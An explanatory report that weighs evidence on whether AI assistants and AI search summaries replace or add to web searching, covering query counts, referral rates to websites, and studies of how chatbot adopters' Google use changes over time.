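# Do AI assistants replace or expand information seeking? Evidence, precedents and forecasts

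## What does it mean to say AI answers replace or expand information seeking?

Information seeking is what people do when they want to learn something, such as asking a friend, opening a reference book, or typing a few words into a search engine. In this report, "conventional search" means a search engine such as Google or Bing returning a page of links. For about two decades, people usually looked things up online this way, then opened one or more of the linked websites. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 popularized asking an AI assistant, or chatbot, which is a conversational program that answers in its own words. Search engines now write answers too.

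AI answers are already common in search. By mid-2026, about 40 percent of US Google searches showed an AI Overview, an AI-written summary that usually appears above the links, according to *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026). ChatGPT handles about a fifth as many searches as Google, according to a figure OpenAI released in November 2026. That figure includes only requests that triggered a web search, as Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) note in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*.

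Substitution means using an AI answer in place of a search or visit that would otherwise have happened, such as asking a chatbot for the boiling point of ethanol instead of googling it. Expansion covers questions, searches or visits that would not have happened without the AI answer, such as follow-up questions about a parent's prescription. The same person can do both, so the dispute is about which effect is larger and what to count.

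### One question, four systems

Google's current guide for website owners gives the example of someone who wants to know how to fix a lawn full of weeds. What happens next depends on where they ask.

A conventional search engine does most of its work before anyone enters a query. Google's technical documentation describes three stages: a program called a crawler downloads pages, Google analyses and stores them in an index, and the search engine matches each query against that index. The person sees a ranked list of titles with short extracts and usually has to open a page to learn much. A visit to a website that starts with a click in a search engine or chatbot is called a referral. If the person leaves without clicking through to any outside website, the search is called a zero-click search. Such searches happened before AI summaries existed, when Google was already showing short passages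 from websites at the top of its results.

An AI Overview draws on the same index. *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) reproduces Google's account of the steps. Google's systems check that the ranked results are relevant and pass extracts from them to a language model. The model may also run related searches, a technique Google calls query fan-out. For the lawn, these might include "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". The model then writes a summary and attaches links to pages that support it. The ordinary results still appear further down, but a few sentences on mowing height and herbicide may be all the person wanted. In that case, the gardening site that helped to supply the answer gets no visit. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), a study of 900 US users, found that people clicked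 on cited sources in only about 1 percent of visits to an overview.

AI Mode is Google's separate conversational search page. It has its own tab and takes follow-up questions (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining AI Mode*), so the lawn owner can then ask which of the treatments is safe for a dog. It gives a written answer with supporting links instead of a ranked list, and a site gets a visit when someone follows one of those links. Google's *AI features and your website* recommends AI Mode for questions that might once have taken several searches. In October 2026 data from the analytics firm Similarweb, AI Mode accounted for 6.8 percent of searches (Goodwin, 2026, *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*). The boundary between AI Mode and AI Overviews is blurring, and in August 2026 Google was testing overviews that open as a fuller answer with the follow-up box already loaded (Schwartz,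 2026, *Google Testing Making AI Overviews Into AI Mode Responses*).

A chatbot may answer from what it learned in training, or it may search the web. In the first case, it consults no website at that moment, and there may be no link to click. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT searches automatically when a question would benefit from current information. It typically rewrites the question into one or more targeted queries, sends them to outside search providers, sometimes follows up with narrower queries, and writes an answer with citations that the user can open. General advice on weeds might not need a search, but a question about this year's rules on a particular herbicide probably would need one.

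AI search is a general term for systems that retrieve web pages in response to a query and write an answer based on them. It covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and chatbots that search the web, but not chatbots that answer from training alone. An AI search system can use a site's text without any person seeing the site.

### What websites got from search engines

That matters because much of the open web makes its money from visitors. The open web consists of pages that anyone can read, and that search engines and AI developers can collect, without payment or login. Sites let search engines copy their pages, and search engines sent them visitors in return. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, call the relationship symbiotic, because publishers needed the visitors and a search engine without good pages to link to would soon have lost its users.

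Penske Media, the owner of *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, sued Google. Its *Complaint* (2025) lists three sources of income that depend on visitors: advertisements shown to them, commissions when they follow a link and buy something, and subscriptions, which often begin with a free article. This is one party's account in a lawsuit, but there is little dispute that visits produce income in these ways. Agarwal and Sen add less direct benefits, including data about the audience and a relationship with readers who may come back on their own. On sites that rely on volunteers, such as an encyclopaedia or a help forum, some visitors become contributors.

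None of this was set out in a contract. Google takes no payment for crawling or ranking a page, and it did not promise anyone traffic. Penske argued that Google itself had spoken of a "fundamental fair exchange" with the web, a phrase that Digital Content Next, a publishers' trade body, repeated in its account of the hearing. Judge Amit Mehta dismissed the case, writing that "an expectation is not an agreement," as quoted in *Are AI Overviews killing websites?* (Rao, 2026). Penske has appealed. Until 2026, Liu explains, a site could keep its text out of AI Overviews only by giving up search traffic. Since August 31, 2026, Google has offered every site a setting that removes it from the overviews, and Google says that using it does not affect the site's ordinary ranking.

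### Three quantities

"Information seeking" can refer to at least three quantities, and they need not move together.

**Questions asked** is the number of requests people make to any system, whether a search engine or a chatbot. It is hard to count. Shi and colleagues count Google use in queries and ChatGPT use in sessions, and one session can contain many questions. Query fan-out adds another difficulty, because one human question can set off a dozen machine searches. A tally of searches would then rise even if people asked no more questions than before.

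**Visits to sources** is the number of times a person opens a page on the website that holds the information. A crawler's download does not count because it brings the site no advertising or subscription revenue.

**New material written** is what people add to the open web: articles, reviews, forum answers, encyclopaedia edits.

AI answers can expand the number of questions people ask while reducing both visits to websites and new writing. Suppose the lawn owner used to run two searches over a weekend and open three pages, but now asks AI Mode ten questions and opens one page. Questions have gone up fivefold and visits have fallen by two thirds. If enough readers do the same, and the gardening site lets its lawn columnist go, new material falls as well, even though people are asking more about lawns than ever.

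People often confuse these quantities in public debate. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) describes a dispute in which publishers argue that an overview satisfies readers before they click, while Google argues that overviews make searching easier and so may increase both searches and visits. Evidence that people search more supports only Google's claim about searches, not its claim about visits. The paper also describes how the damage could spread, with fewer visits reducing publishers' revenue, which weakens the incentive to write and leaves AI answers with less to draw on. Each of these steps needs evidence, since some people write without pay, and a publisher with a licensing deal might keep its writers while losing readers.

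### The arithmetic of visits

The relation between questions and visits, at least, is a matter of definition. Call each route to a website a channel: conventional searches, searches with an overview, AI Mode, each chatbot. Then

visits = sum over channels of (number of uses × visits per use)

Visits can therefore fall in two ways. A channel may send fewer people onward each time someone uses it, as when an overview appears above the links. Or people may move from a channel that sends many visitors onward to one that sends few, even if neither channel changes. The referral rate is the share of searches or chatbot sessions that lead to at least one referral. Using records from US desktop computers between October 2024 and July 2025, Shi and colleagues found a rate of 31.1 percent for Google queries and 5.4 percent for ChatGPT sessions. If 100 queries became 100 sessions at those rates, the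 number leading to a visit would fall from about 31 to about 5. This is only a rough guide, since a session is not the same unit as a query and people use the two products for different tasks.

How much extra asking would make up for a fall in visits per use? Start with *n* uses that bring *r* visits each, for a total of *nr*. Let visits per use fall by a fraction *d*, to *r*(1 − *d*). To get back to *nr*, the number of uses has to rise to *n*/(1 − *d*). As a fraction of the original number, the increase is

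1/(1 − *d*) − 1 = *d*/(1 − *d*)

Suppose 1,000 searches used to bring 600 visits. If visits per search fall by half, it takes 2,000 searches to bring 600 visits again. If they fall by 90 percent, it takes 10,000 searches.

Liu cites two randomized experiments in which overviews cut clicks by about 40 percent on the searches where they appear. The number of those searches would have to rise by about two thirds to keep total clicks from them unchanged. The required rise across all searches is smaller, because most results pages still carry no overview. If overviews appear on 40 percent of searches, and those searches used to produce as many clicks on average as any others, clicks per search fall by 16 percent overall, and searches would have to rise by about 19 percent to make up for it.

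The formula favors the optimistic side by assuming that the additional questions send people to websites as often as the old ones do. If people ask more questions because they no longer have to open pages, the extra questions will bring few visits and the required increase will be larger. Even if total visits break even, they can shift substantially between sites, for example from a newspaper to a retailer.

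### Why a trend is not enough

The effect of AI answers on a website's traffic is the difference between the traffic it gets and the traffic it would have had without them, and nobody can observe the latter. Comparing traffic before and after AI answers arrived can mislead, because visits might have dropped anyway as an election ended or readers moved to video. Visits might also have grown without AI answers, so flat traffic can hide a loss. Comparing chatbot users with everyone else has a similar flaw, because people choose whether to use a chatbot, and those who do may already have been unusually heavy searchers.

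Researchers have two main ways of estimating the missing comparison. One is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan used it to compare about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with the German versions of the same articles, because Google made AI overviews standard for US users in May 2024 but not in the main German-speaking markets that year. Monthly visits from search engines to the average English article fell 16 percent, from 4,222 in the five months before the change to 3,559 in the eight months after. Visits to the German articles also fell, from 624 to 557, or 11 percent, so attributing the whole English decline to AI would overstate its effect. English articles kept 84.3 percent of their earlier traffic and German ones kept 89.2 percent, which means English traffic was about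 5.5 percent lower than if it had fallen at the German rate.

The estimate depends on that last assumption. The English and German series did move closely together before May 2024, which supports it, but Agarwal and Sen object that the method cannot rule out some other event that affected only one group over the same months. The estimate is also diluted because only about 40 percent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States.

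The other method is the randomized experiment, which assigns people to treatments by chance. With enough people, the groups are alike on average in everything else, so a later difference between them can be attributed to the treatment, within a margin for chance. Agarwal and Sen recruited 1,065 US participants in early 2026 and had them install a browser extension. The extension left Google unchanged for one group, while for another it removed the AI Overview and moved the remaining results up to fill the gap. A third group went to AI Mode, but so many dropped out that Agarwal and Sen treat those results as exploratory. On searches that would not have produced an overview anyway, the two main groups clicked at about the same rate, as expected if the groups were comparable.

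This is stronger causal evidence than the Wikipedia comparison, but it is narrower. Participants were volunteers on desktop computers, observed for up to two weeks, which is little time for habits to change. The design also cannot detect any effect on what people write for the web, because both groups were searching the same web.

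## Are people asking more questions in total?

People are almost certainly asking more questions in total, but nobody has published a count showing how many more. Google and OpenAI have the best data, and each releases only parts of it.

### What Google has disclosed

On October 28, 2026, Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, told investors that Google's queries were growing faster year on year than at any time in the past five years. He credited the company's AI investments and said that commercial queries were growing too. He had been making similar remarks for a year. He spoke of an "expansionary moment" on an October 2025 call, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Q3 Report*, and said in his *Q1 2026 earnings call* remarks that people were "coming back to Search more".

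These statements give a rank or a direction but no figures. Abu-Fadel (2026) notes in *Google Search query growth hits five-year high* that Alphabet gave no total, no growth rate and no split between products. It also didn't say whether AI answers lead to extra follow-up searches. Pichai's claim would fit annual growth of 2, 3, 2, 3 and then 4 percent, but it would also fit the same first four years followed by 15 percent.

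Alphabet publishes growth figures for clicks on ads, which it has to count because advertisers pay for them. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that these clicks rose 8 percent in the third quarter of 2026 and 11 percent over the first nine months. Growth in the first half must therefore have been around 12 or 13 percent, so growth in ad clicks was slowing while growth in queries was speeding up. Search revenue growth also slowed, from 19 percent in the first quarter to 12 percent in the third. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT's Search Volume Is Now a Fifth of Google's* (Ehsan, 2026) quotes Google's chief business officer as saying that AI Mode earns less. Many of the additional queries may be follow-ups with no product to advertise, or AI Mode may show fewer ads. The published figures fit both explanations.

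### OpenAI's one-fifth

Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product, gave OpenAI's one-fifth figure at a company dinner in New York on November 2, 2026. Reports differ on what he counts. Ehsan quotes him as including basically anything people would traditionally have taken to a search engine. According to *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026), he counts each question that sends ChatGPT to the web. 凤凰网's *OpenAI称ChatGPT搜索量已达谷歌20%* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report in The Verge, gives the same rule as Schwartz and adds that the count excludes definitions and simple instructions.

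Different questions count under the two rules. A question about the boiling point of ethanol counts under the first, but under the second it counts only if ChatGPT looks up the answer. A request for a ten-page briefing on a competitor may trigger a web search, although few people would have typed it into Google. Fry also did not say where his Google number came from, or what period or region it covered.

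Ahrefs, a company that sells search marketing tools, puts Google at 13.7 billion searches a day, so a fifth would be about 2.7 billion. In spring 2025, OpenAI reported just over a billion ChatGPT web searches in a week (The Decoder's *ChatGPT search hits a billion weekly queries*), or about 1 percent of Google's volume. For the claim to be true, ChatGPT's searches would have had to grow about nineteenfold in a year and a half.

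ChatGPT running 2.7 billion searches a day is a lot, but it is possible. MediaPost's *Search Fills Gaps For AI Chat Queries* reports that ChatGPT searched the web for 34.5 percent of queries in February 2026, based on an analysis of more than a billion lines of US browsing data by the marketing software firm Semrush. At that rate, 2.7 billion searches would take nearly 8 billion prompts a day. OpenAI had reported 2.5 billion daily prompts in July 2025, up from 1 billion eight months earlier, according to Gizmodo. Prompts would have had to triple in sixteen months, which is slower than they had been growing.

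The count also depends on how often the model searches the web. Semrush found that the share of ChatGPT sessions using web search varied between 15 and 66 percent over about sixteen months, during which OpenAI released and updated many models. If a new model searches twice as often, ChatGPT's search count doubles even though users are asking the same questions.

Outside estimates are lower. Ahrefs put ChatGPT at about 12 percent of Google's search volume in February 2026, and Ehsan cites a figure of 7.5 percent from seoClarity, another search marketing firm. Ahrefs started from ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily prompts, which equal 18 percent of Google's 13.7 billion daily searches, so it must have counted about two thirds of the prompts as searches.

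User totals are weak evidence of whether people are asking more questions. Fry said that ChatGPT had gone from 1 billion to 1.2 billion weekly users in two months, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already given the higher figure in September. Google's Gemini app has 1 billion monthly users. Many people presumably use both, and a person who sends a chatbot one message a week counts as much as one who uses it all day.

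### What people ask chatbots

The best-known evidence on how much ChatGPT use is information seeking is a 2025 study by OpenAI and academic economists, released through the National Bureau of Economic Research. Between mid-2024 and mid-2025, the share of messages seeking information rose from 14 to 24 percent, while writing fell from 36 to 24 percent. Practical guidance, such as advice on how to do something, stayed at 29 percent. By mid-2025, everything else, including programming and casual conversation, made up about 23 percent. Over the same year, messages unrelated to work rose from 53 to 73 percent of the total (all figures as reported by Search Engine Journal).

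A strict count of searches would include only the 24 percent of prompts that seek information. But people used to google many of the questions that fall under practical guidance, and adding that category brings the share to 53 percent. At 2.5 billion prompts a day, the strict count gives 600 million searches, or about 4 percent of Google's volume, and the looser count gives 1.3 billion, or nearly 10 percent. Two thirds of writing requests asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or summarize text that the user supplied, so they don't belong in a count of searches.

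Most prompts in the Semrush data, which run to February 2026, bear little resemblance to search queries. For most of the study period, between 65 and 85 percent of prompts matched nothing in the firm's database of 27 billion search keywords. In one of Semrush's examples, a manager describes a 12-person remote team that keeps missing deadlines and asks what to change about the weekly meetings. The five most common prompts included "hello", "hola" and "google".

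The unmatched prompts may reflect new wording rather than new demand. Ten years ago the same manager might have typed "run better team meetings" and read three articles. Shopping is a clearer case of an old need being brought to chatbots, since people looked for products online long before they could ask a chatbot about them. In a sample from the analytics firm Sensor Tower, shopping grew from 7.8 to 9.8 percent of ChatGPT prompts in the first half of 2025, while total prompts grew by nearly 70 percent (Bain).

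### What the panels show

Panel data come from firms that track a sample of people's devices, so they don't depend on what Google or OpenAI chooses to disclose, but they do depend on what the analyst counts. Rand Fishkin, co-founder of the audience research firm SparkToro, combined panels from Similarweb and Datos for October 2024. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT's Search Marketing Share vs Google* (2024) reports his finding that Google had 83.5 percent of searches and ChatGPT had 4.3 percent, a ratio of about 19 to 1. Five months later, he published another comparison, which put the ratio at 373 to 1, as reported in *Google Search is 373x bigger than ChatGPT search* (2025). The ratios differ because the first calculation treated every prompt as a search and ignored apps, while the second tried to count only prompts that resembled searches, not because ChatGPT had shrunk.

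*AI Is Much Bigger*, a study by the marketing agency Graphite using Similarweb data from late 2025, gives a much higher figure. It found that use of the five largest chatbots equaled 56 percent of search engine use worldwide and 34 percent in the United States, where chatbot sessions had more than quadrupled in a year. But it compares sessions of any kind, so an hour of coding help counts the same as a quick weather check. It also counts both app sessions and website visits for chatbots, but only website visits for search engines. This leaves out searches in Google's own app and makes chatbot use look larger by comparison.

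Counts of conventional search are also imprecise. Microsoft's Bing is about 9 percent of Google's size based on Ahrefs's numbers, but a little over 2 percent based on Fishkin's.

The panel data and the companies' own figures both show that chatbot use has grown quickly. The panel data also show no sign of a collapse at Google, and Fishkin found that Google searches had risen over the year before his March 2025 report.

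### A rough total for 2023 and 2026

Any total rests on assumptions, because no source counts both years in the same way. The table below uses Ahrefs's figure of 13.7 billion Google searches a day for 2025 and projects it backward and forward at a constant yearly growth rate. It assumes that Google's count includes AI Mode. It also assumes 100 million search-like chatbot questions a day in 2023. That number is a guess, but an error in it would hardly change the result.

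ChatGPT is also only part of the chatbot market. Its share of chatbot app use fell from 69.1 percent in January 2025 to 45.3 percent a year later, according to data from the analytics firm Apptopia in Fortune (2026). The middle and high cases multiply ChatGPT's figure by about 2.2, on the assumption that each chatbot's share of questions matches its share of app use. The low case includes only ChatGPT.

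| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's yearly growth | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| ChatGPT searches as a share of Google's, 2026 | 7.5% | 12% | 20% |
| Google searches a day, 2023 | 13.2 bn | 12.4 bn | 11.3 bn |
| Google searches a day, 2026 | 14.0 bn | 14.4 bn | 15.1 bn |
| Search-like chatbot questions a day, 2026 | 1.0 bn | 3.8 bn | 6.7 bn |
| Total a day, 2023 | 13.3 bn | 12.5 bn | 11.4 bn |
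| Total a day, 2026 | 15.0 bn | 18.2 bn | 21.7 bn |
| Change | +13% | +45% | +90% |

No single assumption accounts for the spread. The middle case gives an increase of 45 percent. Changing only Google's growth rate moves that to 33 or 67 percent, changing only ChatGPT's share moves it to 34 or 66 percent, and leaving out the other chatbots lowers it to 29 percent. The increase itself is much more certain than its size. The total would have fallen only if Google searches had dropped by more than chatbots added, and both Alphabet's statements and Fishkin's panel data suggest that Google searches grew.

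### New questions or more steps?

The number of queries can rise without any rise in the number of things people want to know. If someone asks an assistant how to get rid of moss, gets advice about a chemical, and replies that they have a dog, the system records two prompts, though the second only fixes the answer to the first. People rephrased their Google searches too, so this inflates the growth only if assistants take more steps per need than search engines did.

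There are signs that people are asking more questions in total. Semrush found between 1.16 and 1.21 queries per ChatGPT session for most of 2025, rising to 1.75 by February 2026. That would raise the number of prompts by nearly half even if the number of sessions stayed the same. *How Google Is Quietly Turning Millions of People Into AI Users* (Chow, 2026) describes how Google has also been making it easier to move from a results page into a conversation. AI Mode accounts for 6.8 percent of Google searches. If half of those are follow-ups that would not have been separate searches before, they make up 3.4 percent of Google's total, which would be most of a year's increase if searches grow by 5 percent a year.

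Counting each automatic search would inflate OpenAI's figure further. Fry's wording suggests that OpenAI counts each question once, but the company has not published its method.

Longer queries, by contrast, can reduce the number of searches even when people need just as much information. Kanchwala reports in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* that AI Mode queries are about three times as long as conventional ones, and that one in five involves voice, images or documents. Someone who asks for "a quiet dishwasher under $700 that fits a 45 cm gap" may be doing in one query what used to take three.

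A rough estimate of the splitting starts with the middle case, which adds about 5.7 billion queries a day between 2023 and 2026. Dividing the chatbot questions by 1.75, so that each session counts as one need, removes 1.6 billion. Excluding the assumed AI Mode follow-ups removes another 0.5 billion. Some people also put the same question to both a chatbot and Google, and if that happens with a quarter of chatbot needs, removing the duplicates subtracts another 0.5 billion. That leaves an increase of about 3 billion a day, a little over half of the original increase and about 24 percent of the 2023 total.

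A reasonable guess is that half of the growth reflects additional needs, but the true share could be much higher or lower because the quarter is an assumption and a session can contain several unrelated questions. Questions that move from Google to ChatGPT do not affect the estimate, because they leave one count and enter the other. Finding out whether individuals google less after they start using a chatbot requires different data, which follow the same people over time.

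Even these 3 billion questions are new only to search engines and chatbots. People once took some of them to a colleague, a pharmacist or a cookbook, and no log recorded them. The manager with the late-running team might have asked a friend over lunch. The difference hardly matters to a website, since the friend was never going to send it a visitor. But it means that query counts cannot establish whether people are more curious than they were in 2023.

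## Do people who take up a chatbot use search engines less?

People who take up a chatbot probably do use search engines less, but not straight away. Three studies each followed a group of Americans from before they took up a chatbot until some weeks or months afterward. In all three, searches held steady or rose at first. The two studies that continued past the twentieth week then found falls of 22 and 39 percent. The direction of the change is more certain than its size, because people choose when to start using a chatbot. The one test based on a date that users did not choose found no overall change, though people who had searched little before did cut back.

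### The case for expansion

People who argue that chatbots add to search usually cite two findings. Similarweb found that about 95 percent of ChatGPT users still visit Google. Semrush compared people's Google use before and after they started using ChatGPT, and found that it held steady or rose. Both firms sell search-marketing tools, so they have an interest in businesses continuing to care about Google. The argument therefore needs close scrutiny, and its reasoning also has problems.

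The 95 percent figure counts people, so it still includes someone who goes from 40 Google searches a week to two. Shi and colleagues found that the share of active US desktop households that used Google in a given month stayed near 49 percent between October 2024 and July 2025. Among the households they could track throughout, searches per household fell from March onward, although some of that decline may be seasonal.

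The overlap would also be high whether chatbots replaced searches or added to them. Most people online use Google for something, and people with a lot to look up tend to use every tool available. The economist Matthew Gentzkow faced the same problem with newspapers. People who read the print edition were more likely to read online too, even though the two were substitutes.

Semrush's comparison is better because it measures the same people twice, but people often take up a new tool when something in their lives has changed. A woman who starts a nursing course in September may open a ChatGPT account that week and also google far more than she did in August. The course would have caused both changes. Comparing her with people who never took up ChatGPT would not solve this, since they did not start a nursing course.

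*Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) compared different weeks for the same person. Weeks with one chatbot visit had about 6.6 more search-engine visits and about 2.4 more distinct websites than weeks with none, even after adjusting for how often the person checked email, a rough measure of time online. Busy weeks probably bring more of both chatbot and search use, since opening a chatbot once is unlikely to cause nearly seven more search-engine visits. Gholami and colleagues call the result descriptive.

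### The first adopters

All three teams use data from Comscore, a measurement firm that records which web addresses its panel members open on their home computers. Panel members started using chatbots at different times, so the researchers can compare those who have just started with those who will start later, using difference-in-differences with a separate starting date for each person. Later adopters make a better comparison than people who never adopt because they are more likely to resemble early adopters. The nursing-course problem remains, though, because at the time of the comparison the later adopters have not yet encountered whatever will prompt them to start.

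The earliest evidence comes from *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior* (Padilla, Lam and colleagues, 2025). LLMs, or large language models, are the programs behind chatbots. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*, the study covered more than a million US desktop users in 2022 and 2023, including 2,041 who adopted ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing Chat or Google's Bard, the forerunner of Gemini. Adopters were people who visited a chatbot at least once a week for three weeks in a row.

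The adopters' searches did not change detectably for about 20 weeks, then fell to 21.7 percent below their earlier average. Padilla and colleagues think people spent those months learning which questions a chatbot handled well, and only then stopped checking its answers on Google. The data end in December 2023, so only people who started by about mid-August could be followed past week 20. The drop was therefore measured only in very early users, whose chatbots were much worse than today's.

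Searches containing words such as "how", "why" or "which" fell sharply, while searches for the name of a particular website held steady. A chatbot can explain why bread goes stale, but it doesn't help someone who only wants to reach their bank's login page. This difference makes the result more convincing, because both kinds should have fallen if adopters had just been spending less time online.

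Total browsing barely changed, but less of it went to small websites. Padilla and colleagues ranked sites by traffic and divided them into four groups with equal total traffic. The top group had seven sites, and the bottom group had about 4.5 million. After people took up a chatbot, their page requests to the bottom group fell by 41.8 percent, while requests to the 500 largest sites did not fall significantly. The team's slides, also titled *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, list losses at education sites and at Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, but none at Reddit or Wikipedia.

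Gholami and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that chatbots complement search more than they replace it. They studied a slightly later group, 4,394 people who took up a chatbot between August 2023 and January 2024. Searches jumped around the time of adoption and then gradually declined. The number of different websites people visited each week rose at once and was still above its earlier level several weeks later. But the study followed people for only 12 weeks, and its estimates for the last few weeks are so imprecise that Gholami and colleagues decline to make a firm causal claim about search. The fall that Padilla and colleagues found appeared only after week 12.

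The two teams' findings on websites are harder to reconcile. London Business School's *How Gen AI is changing online consumer behaviour* sums up the Padilla paper as showing that people browse fewer sites, while Gholami and colleagues found that they visit more. Part of the gap could come from the different follow-up periods or from what each team counted. For example, someone who used to read ten pages on one gardening site and now reads one page on each of four sites visits more sites but fewer pages. Neither team has tested these explanations.

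Gholami and colleagues also tracked 308 Chrome users in 2025, most of them recruited through Facebook advertisements. Even among the 187 who used chatbots, only about 8 percent of browsing sessions involved one. Sessions with both a chatbot and a search engine included 20.8 websites on average, compared with 17.1 for sessions with search alone. Most of that gap seems to reflect longer sessions. When the researchers compared sessions by the same person and adjusted for length, about two extra sites remained. These figures show that people use the two tools together, but not whether they now search less than they would without chatbots.

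### After ChatGPT could search the web

OpenAI released web search in ChatGPT to paying subscribers on October 31, 2024, to people with free accounts on December 16, and to people without an account on February 5, 2025. Shi and colleagues' data cover all three dates, so their study is the most relevant of these studies to AI search.

Their main panel contains 45,386 households that each made at least four page visits in every month from October 2024 to July 2025. Of these, 1,008 began using ChatGPT regularly during that time. The researchers counted each results page a household loaded on Google, Bing or Yahoo, and compared adopters with households that had not yet started. The table gives the change in weekly searches per household, with the change as a percentage of the pre-adoption average in brackets.

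| Weeks since adoption | All adopters | Adopted before February 5, 2025 | Adopted on or after February 5, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | +8.8 (+25%) | +13.0 (+35%) | +6.2 (+18%) |
| 4–19 | −5.7 (−16%) | −0.5 (−1%) | −14.8 (−43%) |
| 20–30 | −13.8 (−39%) | −13.7 (−37%) | not reported |

Households that adopted ChatGPT searched more in the first month, but over the full 31 weeks they made an average of about 208 fewer searches than expected, or 19 percent fewer. The 39 percent figure for the final weeks is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 13 to 65 percent. That range includes the 21.7 percent that Padilla and colleagues found, so the data do not establish that newer chatbots replace more searches than the first ones did.

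A temporary need, such as planning a wedding, could lead someone to try ChatGPT and also search more for a while, which would explain the early rise. Once the need passed, searches would return to their old level rather than fall 39 percent below it, unless the weeks just before adoption were already unusually busy. Shi and colleagues looked for a build-up of searches over the three months before adoption and did not detect one, though with about a thousand households they could have missed a small one.

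The paper's evidence that the chatbot's web search itself makes a difference comes from comparing earlier and later adopters. People who started after February 5 could use the feature from their first week, and their use of search engines fell within about a month. For earlier adopters, it didn't fall until about week 20. Shi and colleagues call the comparison suggestive. They chose their statistical method after trying alternatives, and it also showed a difference between the two groups before adoption, when there should have been none.

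The timing of the declines also leaves their cause uncertain. Households that adopted between October and early February reached week 20 between late February and late June 2025, and the later group's decline began in March at the earliest, so both declines happened in much the same months. This fits the view that ChatGPT became a better substitute for Google once everyone could search with it, but it would also fit an adopter group with many students, whose searches dropped when classes ended. The comparison households adjust for summer only if they contain a similar share of students.

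### A date that users did not choose

People choose when to start using a chatbot, so Shi and colleagues used the February 5 opening, a date set by OpenAI, as a natural experiment. They compared 945 households that had already been using ChatGPT without an account, and so gained web search that day, with 429 households that had used Google's Gemini but never ChatGPT. They followed both groups from 18 weeks before the change to 25 weeks after it.

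ChatGPT use rose in the first group, while the estimated average change in conventional searches was almost exactly zero. The margin of error was about 3.7 searches a week in either direction, so a modest rise or fall could have gone unnoticed.

The average combines different results for light and heavy searchers. When Shi and colleagues split the households at 18.5 searches a week, the lighter half cut back by 3.7 searches a week, or 35.8 percent. The estimated fall was smaller, at 2.8 searches or about 27 percent, when they used all the earlier weeks as the baseline instead of only the last one. The heavier half showed a small rise that could easily be chance.

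The lighter half made 3.7 fewer searches a week but recorded only 0.11 more ChatGPT sessions. That is 34 lost searches for each additional session, more than any ordinary conversation would replace. Some of this mismatch must be a recording problem, because the data miss most sessions by people without an account. Only 348 panel households are recorded as opening such a conversation in the ten months, whereas 936 show message activity without an account in July 2025 alone. Conversations that people were already having could also have started to replace searches once ChatGPT could look things up. Still, the mismatch is a reason to treat the 36 percent figure with some caution.

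The test is also narrower than the adoption studies. It measures what happens when a chatbot that people already use gains web search, so the baseline already reflects any drop in searches from when they first took up ChatGPT. The comparison households were using an AI assistant too, and if Gemini replaced some of their Google searches over the same months, the method would subtract that drop from the estimate for ChatGPT. An average effect of zero is therefore compatible with a large fall in searches after adoption.

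### The 9.4 percent figure

An earlier version of the paper estimated that access to ChatGPT Search cut conventional searches by 9.4 percent, rising to 17.0 percent after twenty weeks. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported those figures in July 2026, but the version of November 12, 2026 no longer uses the estimate.

The earlier version combined all three opening dates and compared households that gained access with households that had used neither ChatGPT nor Anthropic's Claude. It acknowledged that chatbot users may differ from non-users in ways that affect how their searching changes over time. It also included a stricter test among ChatGPT users only, comparing those who gained search in December with those who had to wait until February. This test showed a smaller fall of 4.9 percent, which grew to 8.2 percent after twenty weeks.

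The new version is stricter still because its comparison group already used AI. That probably explains some of the change from 9.4 percent to zero. But the new test also excludes households that had an account, which made up most of the old test. People who sign in may use ChatGPT more and replace more searches with it, so the new result does not prove that the old one was wrong.

The adoption estimate also changed. In the earlier version, the researchers used a different signal in ChatGPT's web traffic to date adoption and found that searches fell by 72.8 percent after week 20, nearly twice the current figure. They warned at the time that the number partly reflected who chose to adopt and when. Because the estimate depends so much on how adoption is defined, it is better evidence that searches fell than of the size of the fall.

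### Time, users and needs

The studies' different lengths explain much of the apparent conflict between them. A new user is still learning what the chatbot can do, may check its answers on Google, and may have started using it because of a demanding task. In the data used by Shi and colleagues, ChatGPT sessions per household tripled in ten months, and about two thirds of the growth came from additional households. When a product grows this quickly, many users are in their first few weeks, so an average across all users will show more Google use than the same people will show a year later. This may partly explain Semrush's result.

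Light searchers cut back on searching and heavy searchers did not, even though heavy searchers have more to replace. Shi and colleagues suggest that the two groups search for different things. Before February 2025, light searchers made a larger share of their clicks on online tools such as math solvers than heavy searchers did, and a smaller share on social media. ChatGPT can solve equations, but people still have to go to YouTube to find a video there.

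The direct evidence for this explanation is weak. After the February opening, clicks from search engines to tool sites fell by about 46 percent and clicks to brands' own sites by about 27 percent. With the second method, both estimates shrink to about 10 percent and could be due to chance. Padilla and colleagues found that question searches fell while searches for named sites did not, which better supports the idea that the type of need matters.

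These findings are compatible with the growth in Google's total searches. At its peak in these data, ChatGPT reached just under 8 percent of active desktop households in a month. If long-standing users made a tenth of all searches and cut their own by 39 percent, the total would fall by about 4 percent, which ordinary growth elsewhere could hide. The same cut per user would be much harder to hide in late 2026, when far more people use ChatGPT and Google reports faster growth in queries. Unless AI Mode and new searchers are offsetting a very large loss, the typical ChatGPT user today has probably cut back by much less than 39 percent.

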